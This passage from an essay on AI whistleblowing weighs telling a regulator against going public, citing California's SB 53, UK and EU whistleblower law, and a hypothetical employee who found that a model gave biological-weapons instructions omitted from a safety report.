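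*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) considers a central office that would investigate reports and offer whistleblowers protection or money, as American financial regulators do. Its main tasks would be attracting reports and processing them. Processing matters more for dangerous capabilities, because an office without people who can test a model could not tell Leila's report from a false alarm.

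### Telling a regulator and telling the public

The unilateralist's curse applies to employees as well as to laboratories. Suppose 50 people at a company know about a model's test results, the company is right to keep them confidential, and each person has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that somebody must reveal them. The chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Posting the results online would let criminals read them, whereas taking them to a regulator would probably lead only to an unnecessary investigation. Employees should therefore be much more willing to report results to a regulator than to publish them.

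The law in several countries makes a similar distinction. SB 53 does not protect employees who go straight to a newspaper. In Britain, workers who do so will rarely be protected, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). They normally have to show that they reasonably believed the information was substantially true, that they were not acting for personal gain, that they had one of three accepted reasons for going outside the organization, and that doing so was reasonable in the circumstances (Linklaters, *Blowing the whistle to the media*). Separate rules apply to exceptionally serious failures.

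The European Union's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects people who go public if they have already reported the problem to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They do not have to report first if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would punish them or are colluding with the wrongdoer.

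These exceptions are necessary because regulators can fail too. An agency may lack the power to act, or have its own reasons for secrecy, as the NSA might with a weakness in encryption. With the unpublished AI study, the agency itself reportedly withheld the findings, so reporting to it would have been pointless. The participants could reasonably have published a summary themselves.

Leila could first tell California's attorney general what the model can do and offer to hand over her test records securely. If the company was still selling the model unchanged three months later, she could announce that the company's safety report omits a serious result about biological weapons and call for independent experts to repeat the test. She should go public sooner if she had good reason to think that someone was about to misuse the model. She should not release the instructions the model gave her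 in either case, since customers and officials can demand an explanation from the company without them.
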